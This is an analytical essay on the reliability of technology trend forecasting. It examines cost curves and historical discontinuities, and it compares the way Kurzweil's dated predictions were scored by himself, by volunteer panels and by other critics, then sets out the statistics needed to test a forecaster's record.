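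Scannell and colleagues offered four explanations. A new drug must improve on every good drug already on the market, including cheap ones whose patents have expired. Regulators ask for more evidence after each safety scandal. Companies tended to add staff and money whenever results disappointed. And researchers may have relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, a method that is fast but may be worse at finding drugs that work in patients. If the last explanation is right, the laboratory curves measured the speed of a step that was not limiting drug discovery.

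This trend also broke. In 2020 Scannell and another group of colleagues reported that the decline had stopped around 2010 and that productivity had since risen. If the decline had continued, a billion dollars would have bought half as many drugs in 2019 as in 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 21 new drugs in 2010, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Spending grew too, so output per dollar rose by less than the number of approvals. The recovery came partly from better genetic evidence about which proteins to target, as Kurzweil would expect, and partly from a shift towards rare diseases and cancers, where companies can often win approval with smaller trials.

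### DNA sequencing and space launch

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracked what its sequencing centres spent to read one human genome from 2001 to 2022. The cost trend changed speed twice in that period.

| Period | Cost of one genome | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95 million to $7.1 million | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million to $7,700 | 5 months |
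| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,700 to $525 | 33 months |

Until 2007 the cost of sequencing a genome fell about as fast as the cost of computing. Then sequencing centres switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once, and the cost fell almost a thousandfold in four years. A forecaster who extended the trend in 2007 would have expected a genome to cost about $14,000 in 2022, 27 times the actual cost.

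A forecaster in October 2011 would instead have been too optimistic. Extrapolating from the previous four years gave a $100 genome by spring 2014, and extrapolating from the whole decade since 2001 gave one by mid-2016. Ultima Genomics announced a $100 genome in 2022 and advertised an $80 one in 2025, though such prices usually cover only the chemicals used, while the institute's figures also include labour and equipment. The slow rate from before 2007 would have given the best forecast, December 2021. The new method had brought a large gain that could happen only once. Afterwards one manufacturer, Illumina, dominated the market and had little reason to cut prices quickly until rivals appeared.

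The price of launching a kilogram into low orbit averaged about $18,500 from 1970 to 2000, with no clear improvement, according to a 2018 estimate by Harry Jones, an engineer at NASA. When President Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972, he said that reusing the vehicle might cut operating costs to a tenth of those of existing rockets. By Jones's estimate, the Shuttle cost $54,500 per kilogram, about three times the average. Its crews and engineers spent months preparing it for each flight, and it flew only 135 times in thirty years, so each mission bore a large share of the programme's fixed costs.

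The fall came with SpaceX's Falcon 9, for which Jones gives $2,720 per kilogram. (The true figure is somewhat higher, because he divides the advertised price by the payload of a rocket that keeps no fuel for landing.) The first large saving came from making the rocket cheap to build rather than from reusing it. SpaceX was already advertising launches at about $62 million in 2016, a year before it first reflew a booster, and in 2024 it charged about $70 million, a small cut after inflation. Reuse lowered SpaceX's own costs and let it launch more than 130 times in 2024, but SpaceX passed little of that saving on to customers in its list price. Extrapolating the flat trend from 2000 would have missed the fall in price.

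Spaceflight also shows how easily a forecaster can pick a misleading measure. Berleant, Kodali and colleagues (2021), in *Moore's law, Wright's law and the Countdown to Exponential Space*, looked for a quantity that grows exponentially and chose spacecraft lifespan. The lifespan of craft sent to explore other bodies doubled every seven years, but most of the growth came before the 1990s. For NASA's missions since then, the doubling time is 17 years.

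Some of that pattern probably comes from how Berleant and colleagues drew the graph. Because many good spacecraft are still working, they plotted each craft's lifespan against the year it stopped working. But a craft that stopped in 1965 cannot have lasted more than about six years, because nobody had sent one to another body before 1959. This limit rises quickly at first and then matters less, which would produce early growth and a later slowdown even if engineers had improved nothing.

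### How often long trends jump

A forecast date will be too early if the trend behind it stalls and too late if the trend suddenly jumps. AI Impacts searched for jumps in 38 trends, including building height and lamp brightness, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, which would be counted as a jump of 95 years.

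*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had one equal to a century or more. Many of these jumps were in sparse or noisy data, where a large departure from the trend means little. The paper counts only ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the atomic bomb.

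On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 3 percent over the 28 years from Kurzweil's 2001 essay to 2029. The true rate could be lower, because AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been abrupt, which should give its sample more jumps than usual. But the rate for modern trends may be higher than the average, because some of the trends cover thousands of years and nine of the ten clear events happened after 1850.

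Changes of speed were more common and matter more for dates. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are an example. The highest temperature at which any of them worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 and 1987 physicists discovered a new family of materials, and the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin, and at the new rate it would have reached room temperature, 293 kelvin, by about 2017. The record at ordinary pressure was still below 140 kelvin that year.

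Some jumps in one curve could have been predicted from another. Aircraft gradually became faster, but they could not compete with ships across the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, they flew about four times as fast as the best liner. Someone tracking the range of aircraft might have expected this jump in crossing speed, which would have surprised anyone who followed only the liners. A capability that needs several things at once can jump in the same way when the last of them arrives.

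The survey counts unexpected advances but not trends that stopped, so it can't be used to estimate how often trends stop. It does include some examples. After the Great Pyramid, nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* concludes that the height of buildings has hardly followed the underlying technology at all. The size of British warships grew along a curve that would have become infinite in the late 1860s. Around that time, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, which was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and Grace's impression is that nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

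### Whether the failures are hand-picked

Defenders of trend forecasting can reply, with some justification, that critics choose these examples because their trends failed. Farmer and Lafond report several clear trend breaks in their data, but found such breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. However, their sample favored trend forecasting because it left out technologies without significant improvement.

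Some technologies have also advanced faster than forecast, as sequencing did after 2007 and spaceflight did in the 1960s. Soon after Sputnik, *Look* magazine pooled scientists' opinions and published a forecast that the first person would orbit the Earth between 1970 and 1980 and that a Moon landing would follow in the 1990s. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961 and Apollo 11 landed in 1969. In *Conservatives*, the aeronautical engineer Clauser (1967) generalised from such cases, writing that engineers are so impressed by the problems in front of them that they imagine a natural barrier where the curve will flatten. One of his examples was the speed of aircraft, but no crewed aeroplane has flown faster than the X-15 rocket plane did in October of that year, when it reached 4,520 miles an hour.

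People who expect decline can extrapolate badly too. The physicist Jonathan Huebner counted important innovations per head and found that the rate was falling. According to Arthur's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005), he calculated that the rate would reach its Dark Ages level in 2024. He said he was not predicting a new dark age, since a larger population would still produce many more innovations in total. The date has passed, but it is hard to say whether the forecast failed because his series, like other milestone counts, depends on what the compiler thinks important.

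A fair test would use a list of trends written before the results were known. Stine's essay contains a small one. He held that all trend curves were rising rapidly and would shoot up towards infinity before 2000. The table shows the trends from his list that can be checked.

| Quantity | Stine's extrapolation in 1961 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human travel | Nearly infinite by 1982 | No increase for fifty years after 1969 |
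| Energy at one person's command | The output of the Sun by 1981 | US energy use per person peaked in the 1970s |
| Life expectancy | People born after 2000 live forever, barring accidents | It has risen, but more slowly in the longest-lived countries since 1990 |
| World population | No room left on Earth early in the 21st century | The growth rate has fallen since the 1960s |
| Circuits in a computer | Four billion, his figure for the brain, possibly by 1970 | Growth continued, and single chips passed four billion transistors in the 2010s |

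Only the computing trend kept growing exponentially for the next half-century, and even its predicted date was about forty years too early. These five curves were not chosen because they had failed, but they are a very small sample, and Stine made failure likely by picking the steepest curves he could find and extending them towards infinity. In the mailing-list post *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) adds that the figure of four billion circuits was guesswork, so the threshold had no better basis than the date. He still thought that Stine might be "more right than wrong" in outline.

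### Whether information technology is an exception

Kurzweil's answer to most of these cases is that the law of accelerating returns shows most clearly in information technologies, and aircraft, reactors and rockets are not information technologies. Kay's review of forecasts from the 1960s supports this distinction, since very few of the expected innovations outside electronics had arrived. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly observes on his blog, The Technium, that most of Kurzweil's curves concern information, while technologies based on energy improve much more slowly.

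There is also a physical reason for it. Engineers can store a bit in less and less material, which saves space, energy and money, but passengers stay the same size, so an airliner must still lift the same weight and push aside the same air. Someone could have worked this out in 1960, before seeing which trends would fail.

Nobody seems to have used it as a boundary then. Stine, for example, put computers and vehicles on the same list. By the time Kurzweil published his essay in 2001, airliners had been flying at the same speed for three decades and American utilities had ordered no new reactors since the 1970s. Because these failures were already known, the fact that his rule excludes them is not evidence for it. The relevant tests are what happened after 2001 and whether people can tell in advance which technologies the rule covers.

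The record is mixed on the first point. Computing kept growing exponentially but did not accelerate, and clock speeds stalled. The cost of sequencing, which is as pure an information technology as biology offers, fell faster than an extrapolation made in 2007 would have predicted, then much more slowly than one made in 2011 would have. AI Impacts found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress in the capacity of communication lines since 1840 or in the ratings of chess programs since 1984, which suggests that such measures can be unusually smooth. But when the first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858, the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic jumped by about 2,000 years of progress. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a long letter would still have arrived sooner by ship.

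The smoothness may depend as much on the kind of measure as on information. Grace separates single features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures closer to its overall purpose or value. The 16 trends in product features had an average of 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 had 0.7. Price-performance is one of the broader measures. Engineers can raise it in many ways, so when one stops working they can turn to another, but they have fewer ways to raise top speed.

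The boundary between fast-improving and slow-improving technologies has been hard to draw in advance. Kelly's blog put solar power and batteries in the slow group in the early 2010s, but the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 90 percent between 2010 and 2023, and solar modules also became far cheaper. Kurzweil counts medicine as an information technology, on the grounds that researchers can now read and edit genes like software. If he is right, Eroom's law describes an information technology that got worse, since the number of new drugs per research dollar kept falling for most of the decade after the first draft of the human genome. If medicine is not an information technology, the computing curves don't support his forecast for life expectancy.

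## Scored records of dated predictions

Cost and speed curves test only whether a trend continues. Kurzweil also published hundreds of predictions about what machines would do by a given year and how people would use them. These test whether a trend leads to a capability and whether that capability comes into common use. Most of the predictions come from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Both Kurzweil and outside volunteers have scored the predictions for 2009, and another group of volunteers has scored those for 2019.

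### Kurzweil's own marks

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counts 147 predictions for 2009 in the book and marks 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 percent, the figure that Diamandis and others repeat.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was only a few years from coming true. He thinks this allowance is fair because the book made predictions for decades rather than single years. Without it, his score is 78 percent. But the allowance fits poorly with his reason for forecasting. He explains in the same report that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and that he began studying trends to time his own products. An inventor who launches a few years before the market is ready has the timing problem the forecasts were supposed to prevent.

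Kurzweil had given himself a higher score earlier that year. After the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong, Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 percent in all. In the full report, he counted 39 more predictions but only 25 more correct ones, which lowered his score to 86 percent. Both scores covered the same book and came after 2009 had ended, so the drop came entirely from how he divided the text into predictions and marked them.

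Kurzweil also writes that his most important predictions may be those implicit in his exponential graphs. He reviews the graphs separately, so the 86 percent is mainly a score for statements about products, habits and institutions and does not measure how well the curves held up.

### Disputed readings

John Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, criticised Ray Kurzweil's prediction record in *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He argues that Kurzweil's clearest successes are often unoriginal and that many of his other predictions have so many loopholes that they can hardly be proved wrong.

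In 2005, Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would embed them in clothing and the environment. Rennie replies that if smartphones are enough to make that true, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, because BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

Rennie also gives Kurzweil little credit for predicting, in a 1990 book, that portable computers would connect people to international networks of libraries and databases. The French government had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals since 1981, and by 1987 French people were using almost three million of them to look up numbers and exchange messages. So the idea was not new, but Kurzweil deserves more credit for the timing than Rennie allows. The 1987 newspaper article from which Rennie takes the French figure also reported that the same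 vision had proved illusory in the United States, so someone extending recent American experience would have expected little from such networks.

The next table sets Kurzweil's defence of four predictions for 2009 beside the difficulty with each.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's defence | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | People carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their sleeves | The book also had people typically wearing at least a dozen networked computers |
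| Three-dimensional chips are commonly used | Most chips of certain kinds, such as image sensors, have stacked layers | Analysts expected such chips to have only about 6 percent of most of the market by 2015 |
| People commonly use telephones that translate speech | Several translation apps came out in 2009 | An app can be on sale without being in common use |
| Displays project images directly onto the eye | Military units and a few companies had them | Very few people had ever used one |

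Kurzweil judges his predictions by two standards. He defends the eye displays by correctly pointing out that he never said they would be common. He did predict that the chips and the telephones would be common, yet most of his evidence is again that they existed. He even cites the 6 percent forecast for 2015 as support. Rennie finds it hard to reconcile these "lawyerly" defences with Kurzweil's complaint that his critics read him too literally.

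Kurzweil's best reply is that critics pick out the failures. He says one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored almost all of the 127 that Kurzweil considers correct. Rennie's article has the same weakness, because a handful of selected examples cannot establish a failure rate. (According to an editor's note, Kurzweil's direct response to Rennie focused heavily on the word "foolproof", which an editor had added to the article by mistake.) Someone other than Kurzweil had to score the whole list to settle the dispute.

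### Two panels of volunteers

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, twice organised assessments of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers, who marked each statement as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, so those who stopped early had still marked a random sample. They allowed Kurzweil two extra years, accepting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

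In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report 531 judgements. Of these, 228 (43 percent) were "true" or "weakly true" and 245 (46 percent) were "false" or "weakly false". They give the first share as 42 percent because they add rounded figures. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so made almost a third of the judgements, but averaging by volunteer changed the shares by only about one percentage point.

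A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, was harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that this group rated 30 percent of the predictions true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong gives its result less weight because he had not randomised the order of the statements. Both groups of outsiders scored the predictions far below 86 percent, but the 13-point gap between them still shows how much the score depends on who does the marking.

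In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned marks and 24 of those marked every statement. They made 3,078 judgements, about 29 for each statement, compared with three in the earlier study. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the shares in the right-hand column.

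| Verdict | Predictions for 2009 | Predictions for 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 52% |

Kurzweil made both sets of predictions in the same book, and the share that was at least weakly true fell from 43 percent at a ten-year horizon to 24 percent at twenty years. Part of the drop may come from stricter marking, because Armstrong gave no grace period the second time. But that can hardly explain why the share of plainly false statements rose from a third to a half. Some readers suspect that Kurzweil was mostly right but early, which only later re-scoring can test.

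The assessors often disagreed. With marks running from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation for a statement is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half the assessors choose each extreme. It averaged 0.97, so two people marking the same statement typically differed by a little more than one step. The standard deviation was highest, at 1.7, for the claim that computation is everywhere and "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue", where the answer depends on which students one has in mind. The assessors agreed completely on only five statements, all of which they marked false.

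A large panel averages out the quirks of individual members, but it can't remove a bias they share. Armstrong found his 2020 assessors through LessWrong, an online community with a strong interest in forecasting, and they may have been unusually strict about wording. They may also have known less than Kurzweil about obscure products already on sale. A commenter on the 2013 results suggested showing assessors Kurzweil's evidence for a prediction and measuring how much their marks changed, which would help separate disagreement about facts from disagreement about wording.

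Armstrong and colleagues consider the score for 2009 impressive because many of the predictions were specific, such as the prediction that unused computing power on the internet would form virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. They treat the result as support for Kurzweil's model of exponential progress, but take his inflated self-assessment as a sign that he learns little from his errors. The first conclusion is harder to accept than the second, because the hit rate for the whole book includes predictions that don't depend on the exponential curves. For example, Kurzweil correctly predicted that most conflicts would be between nations and small bands of terrorists, which no computing trend implies.

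### One prediction or several

Kurzweil counted first 108 and then 147 predictions for 2009, and Armstrong counted 172. The count affects the score because many of the predictions are compound. One prediction was that "intelligent roads" that guide cars automatically would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong split this into two statements, and one of his volunteers marked the claim about intelligent roads false and the claim about local roads true, so Kurzweil scored one out of two. Someone who marked the whole prediction would probably call it false, because the intelligent roads did not exist and the claim about local roads was only that something familiar would remain.

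How strictly someone marks compound predictions can change a score more than any disagreement about the facts. Before recruiting volunteers, Armstrong marked ten of Kurzweil's predictions, chosen at random, and found five at least partly true. A reader marked the same ten but required every part of a prediction to be right, and counted one or two as true. The reader added that Kurzweil would have done better if each sentence had counted separately.

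Suppose a forecaster makes 100 predictions with three parts each, and each part has an 80 percent chance of coming true independently of the others. Someone who marks the parts separately will find about 80 percent correct, while someone who marks each prediction as a whole will find about 51 percent correct, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.512. The lower figure is the relevant one for an investor who needs all three parts to come true.

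The parts of a prediction are often not independent. If a paragraph predicts a device and then describes three uses for it, all four statements fail if nobody builds the device. A marker who counts four successes when the device arrives, but only one failure when it doesn't, can raise the score even if every verdict is correct. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil might have counted this way, though nobody has shown that he did.

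### Where the predictions for 2019 failed

The table takes five predictions from the 2019 list, four failures and a success, and shows which step went wrong in each failure.

| Prediction for 2019 | What had happened by then | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are a prevalent kind of computer circuit | Almost all chips were still silicon | The trend's expected successor |
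| A fully convincing artificial environment for the sense of touch is widely available | Nobody had built one | From trend to capability |
| Phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays at the eye | Virtual reality headsets were on sale, but few people made calls with them | Capability and adoption |
| Most meetings take place remotely | Video calls were cheap, but most people still met in person | Adoption |
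| People use near-unbreakable encryption, but privacy is still a major political issue | Both parts were true | None |

The five statements that every assessor marked false all concern virtual reality. Besides the claims about phone calls and touch, Kurzweil expected that projected images would fool people about whether someone was physically present, and that people would often prefer virtual contact even with a partner who was nearby. Faster chips help to draw the images, but reproducing touch requires equipment that can press on any part of the skin with the right force, and falling computing costs can't be used to predict when that will exist. Because the five failures are closely related, they are weaker evidence than five separate mistakes would be.

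Remote meetings are the clearest case of a delay in adoption. In 2020, most meetings and classes in many countries moved online because the pandemic gave people a strong reason to use video technology, which had hardly changed in a few months. Armstrong was right to tell his assessors to ignore the pandemic, since Kurzweil had described a normal way of life rather than an emergency.

Another prediction was that purely electronic memory would have fully replaced spinning disks. The assessors were almost as divided over this as over the students' computers. Flash memory had taken over in phones and most laptops, but data centres kept buying disks, which had also been improving and were still much cheaper for storing large amounts of data. To predict when one technology will replace another, a forecaster has to project both curves, and a small error in either can move the predicted date by years.

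The predictions that the assessors rated most accurate depended little on any technology curve. They gave an average mark of 1.3 to the prediction that a human underclass would remain an issue, and 1.4 to the one about encryption and privacy. Armstrong defends both predictions. He points out that many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and that it was far from obvious then that databases would record nearly everyone's every move.

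Some of the software predictions also did well, which counts against the view that software would be the bottleneck. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed in 2020 that speech transcription, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had become usable only in the previous few years. The commenter argued that nobody in 1999 would have predicted this by extrapolating from the speech and translation methods of the time, and thought Kurzweil typically overestimated how much hardware and biology would change. Kurzweil's forecast that "massively parallel neural nets" would be in wide use by 2019 was right, even though computing per dollar had fallen well behind his curve.

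Ray Kurzweil's best-known success with a dated prediction comes from a book he wrote in the 1980s, in which he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess suits this kind of forecast unusually well. Players' ratings measure the capability itself, so a forecaster doesn't need to guess what level of some other quantity will produce it, and a single match is enough to settle the question. Few other capabilities have such a scale, and most matter only once people use them widely.

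### Dan Luu's stricter marking

Kurzweil's record is hard to interpret without comparing it to those of other forecasters. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu (2022) scored predictions by people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, counting only those whose dates had passed. He found that 3 percent of the physicist Michio Kaku's predictions were correct, and 10 percent of the business speaker Patrick Dixon's. For Kurzweil, he used the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited when repeating the 86 percent claim, and found 7 percent correct. Several others, including Alvin Toffler, had made predictions too vague to score.

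Luu's figure for Kurzweil is far below those of Armstrong's volunteers. They used different lists as well as different standards, so the gap is not due to strictness alone. Luu mainly objects to what he calls "rounding up", both by futurists when they read the data behind their forecasts and by their admirers when they judge the results. For example, some people credit the designer Buckminster Fuller with predicting Bitcoin because he once spoke of an accounting system that would treat wealth as energy, and computers use energy to produce bitcoins. Luu points out that the system Fuller describes in the full interview doesn't resemble Bitcoin at all.

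Luu's example from Kurzweil is a 2001 forecast about life expectancy. Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would add more than a year every year within ten years. According to Luu, the actual gain at the time was about 0.3 years per year worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. Poor countries catching up also raised the worldwide figure, but only temporarily. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for reaching the milestone from 2011 to 2029. The data available for fitting a curve showed steady or slowing growth, but Kurzweil relied on a rounded number instead.

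To see what good forecasters do differently, Luu also scored some he remembered as successful. He gives the software engineer Steve Yegge 50 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent. Caplan got his perfect score by betting against other people's bold predictions, and a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters know their subject deeply and study their mistakes, while poor ones apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything. He recalls that chip engineers around 2000 widely expected the end of Dennard scaling, which Kurzweil's curve did not account for. Luu's conclusion is plausible, but he acknowledges that he chose his good forecasters because he remembered them as good, so he cannot tell how many equally knowledgeable people were wrong.

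### Three science fiction writers

A fairer sample would consist of people who became famous for something other than making accurate predictions. For this reason, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the leading science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb used only their nonfiction and searched 475 files, about a third of the total. It gave each prediction two points if it was clearly right, one if ambiguous or a near miss, and none if clearly wrong. It also rated difficulty from 1, for something people generally knew already, to 5, for a prescient statement with no trend to support it.

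*The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) considers only predictions made at least 30 years ahead, many of them more than 50. Asimov and Clarke got about half of theirs right and Heinlein about 35 percent. Karnofsky finds Asimov's successes impressive but many of Heinlein's obvious, such as the prediction that there would be no time travel. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) rates the three as not great but not terrible.

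The difficulty ratings are open to dispute. Arb lowered its rating of one of Clarke's predictions after Karnofsky had drafted his article, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change. Even the number of predictions in a text is uncertain. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer used language models to repeat part of Arb's work on a newspaper article by Asimov. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in repeated runs. A more consistent model found 15, compared with Arb's 14. Ten of these matched, and seven of the ten received the same score as Arb's. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so fully independent markers might agree less often.

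On these figures, Asimov and Clarke did about twice as well over 30 years or more as Kurzweil did over 20. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because different people marked the predictions and Kurzweil's may have been harder. Still, they don't support the idea that his curves gave him an advantage over well-informed writers who, in Karnofsky's judgement, were mostly guessing off the cuff.

### Forecasts with and without numbers

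Other researchers have scored whole collections of old technology forecasts. Karnofsky cites overall hit rates of 76 percent in one such study and 37 percent in another, and says they are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the forecasts were. Comparing kinds of forecast within one collection is more informative, because the same people score them all by the same rules.

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright evaluated the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived on time. About 80 percent of those in computing and communications had, compared with less than 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady, long-running improvements in the cost and performance of the underlying components.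 This is good evidence for Kurzweil's view that information technology is easier to forecast, and unlike his own rule, the list was written before the results were known. However, the deadline was fairly loose, since an innovation could arrive at any time in 33 years and still count as correct.

Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020. An expert panel rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, and more accurate about gathering and processing information than about physical effects, such as new weapons. The forecasts had a horizon of 20 to 30 years, close to that of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. But armies plan and pay for much of their technology decades in advance, so the forecasters could partly rely on existing programmes, while Kurzweil had to guess what consumers would buy.

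Neither study isolates the effect of using a quantitative trend, since people can make forecasts about computers without one. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods directly, using many kinds of published technology forecasts. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. They measured accuracy mainly by how close the forecast date was to the actual one. When they instead checked whether the predicted event had happened at all, forecasts that drew on expert opinion had the best record. Trends therefore seem to help most with dating an event that will happen anyway, and a forecaster who uses one still needs other grounds for believing the event will happen.

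## The track record that would validate the method

Much of the argument over Kurzweil's score is about things he could have settled in 1999, such as how many predictions his book contained and how late an event could happen and still count. To validate his method, a forecaster would need to settle them before anyone knew the results. The forecaster would publish a complete list, so that nobody could add successes or drop failures afterwards, and would give each forecast a measurable event, a deadline and a probability. Other people would score the forecasts. They would also score a rival's forecasts on the same questions, because a score means little without a comparison.

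Wording a forecast so that it can be checked is harder than it sounds. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples of old forecasts that can and cannot be checked. A 1972 forecast put atmospheric carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the measurements. A 1964 forecast was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but the result depends on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions. Even forecasts with exact numbers can be hard to check. When researchers checked a 1967 forecast of the American population aged 14 and over, they found two sources that disagreed, one of which only counted people from the age of 15. A careful forecaster would therefore also name the data source to be used for checking the forecast.

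### Easy predictions and simple rules

Weather forecasters learned long ago how little a raw hit rate can show. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. His forecasts were right in 96.6 percent of 2,803 cases, but tornadoes occurred in only 51 of those cases, so always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time (Allan Murphy, "The Finley Affair", 1996).

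That rule would have been useless, whereas Finley correctly forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes. A better measure compares him with someone who issues the same number of tornado warnings at random. That person would be right about 94.7 percent of the time. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, gives Finley's improvement over chance as 36 percent of the gap between that score and a perfect one.

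Easy predictions can hide differences in skill. Suppose a list contains 60 easy predictions, of which any sensible person would get 57 right, and 40 hard ones. A forecaster who gets 8 of the hard ones right scores 65 percent overall, and one who gets 16 right scores 73 percent. The second forecaster got twice as many hard predictions right but scores only eight points higher.

The obvious comparison for a forecast based on a measured trend is a forecast based on a simpler one. Suppose that in 2001 someone had started from the value that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000 and added 50 percent a year, roughly Nordhaus's estimate of the growth rate from 1940 to 2002. For 2023 this gives 2.8 × 10¹³ calculations per second for $1,000. The last point on Kurzweil's chart is 1.3 × 10¹⁴, so the simple rule was too low by a factor of almost five, while his formula was too high by a factor of 83. Adjusting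 for inflation narrows the difference between the two errors, but the simple rule is still closer. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially, but the simple rule also predicts this, so his success doesn't support his further claim that the exponential growth would accelerate.

### How many predictions a test needs

Suppose a simple rule gets 40 percent of a set of predictions right and a forecaster claims to get 60 percent. A test can go wrong by passing a forecaster who is no better than the rule or by failing one who really is better. A one-sided 5 percent test limits the first risk to 5 percent, and 80 percent power limits the second to 20 percent. If p₀ is the rule's hit rate and p₁ the forecaster's, the number of independent predictions needed is approximately

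n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

With rates of 0.4 and 0.6 this comes to 37.1, so the test needs about 38 predictions. The forecaster passes with 21 or more hits. Someone whose true hit rate is 40 percent would pass about 4 percent of the time, and someone whose true rate is 60 percent would pass about 78 percent of the time. Smaller advantages take many more predictions to detect, with 151 needed to tell a 50 percent hit rate from the 40 percent baseline.

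Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, which Armstrong divided into 105 statements, look like more than enough to tell 60 percent from 40. However, the formula assumes that the success of one prediction has no connection with the success of another. If the outcomes of n predictions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 105 predictions and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 105/11.4, or about nine. The standard error of a 24 percent hit rate would then be 14 percentage points instead of 4. A longer list hardly helps, because at this correlation even 1,050 predictions are worth fewer than ten independent ones. For the 105 statements to be worth 38, the average correlation would have to be below about 0.017. Nobody has measured the real figure, and 0.1 is only an example, but the calculation shows how little correlation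 it takes to weaken a long list.

Predictions from a single curve are likely to be strongly correlated because they share its errors. Suppose a forecaster expects three capabilities after 10, 15 and 20 doublings and believes that each doubling takes a year. If it really takes sixteen months, the capabilities arrive in years 13, 20 and 27, and all three predictions fail because of the same mistake. Chance events have a similar effect. In the random-walk model from the back-tests, a shock in year three also affects years ten and twenty, so the errors of a ten-year and a twenty-year forecast have a correlation of √(10/20), or 0.71, even when the forecaster knows the true average growth rate.

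Many predictions of the same event test a forecasting method only once. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Whenever human-level AI arrives, it will settle all the predictions still open, but somebody whose date turns out to be right may have had a good method or may just have been one of many people guessing. One or two predictions from each of many curves, such as those for batteries, solar modules, sequencing and memory, would test trend forecasting much better than a hundred predictions based on computing.

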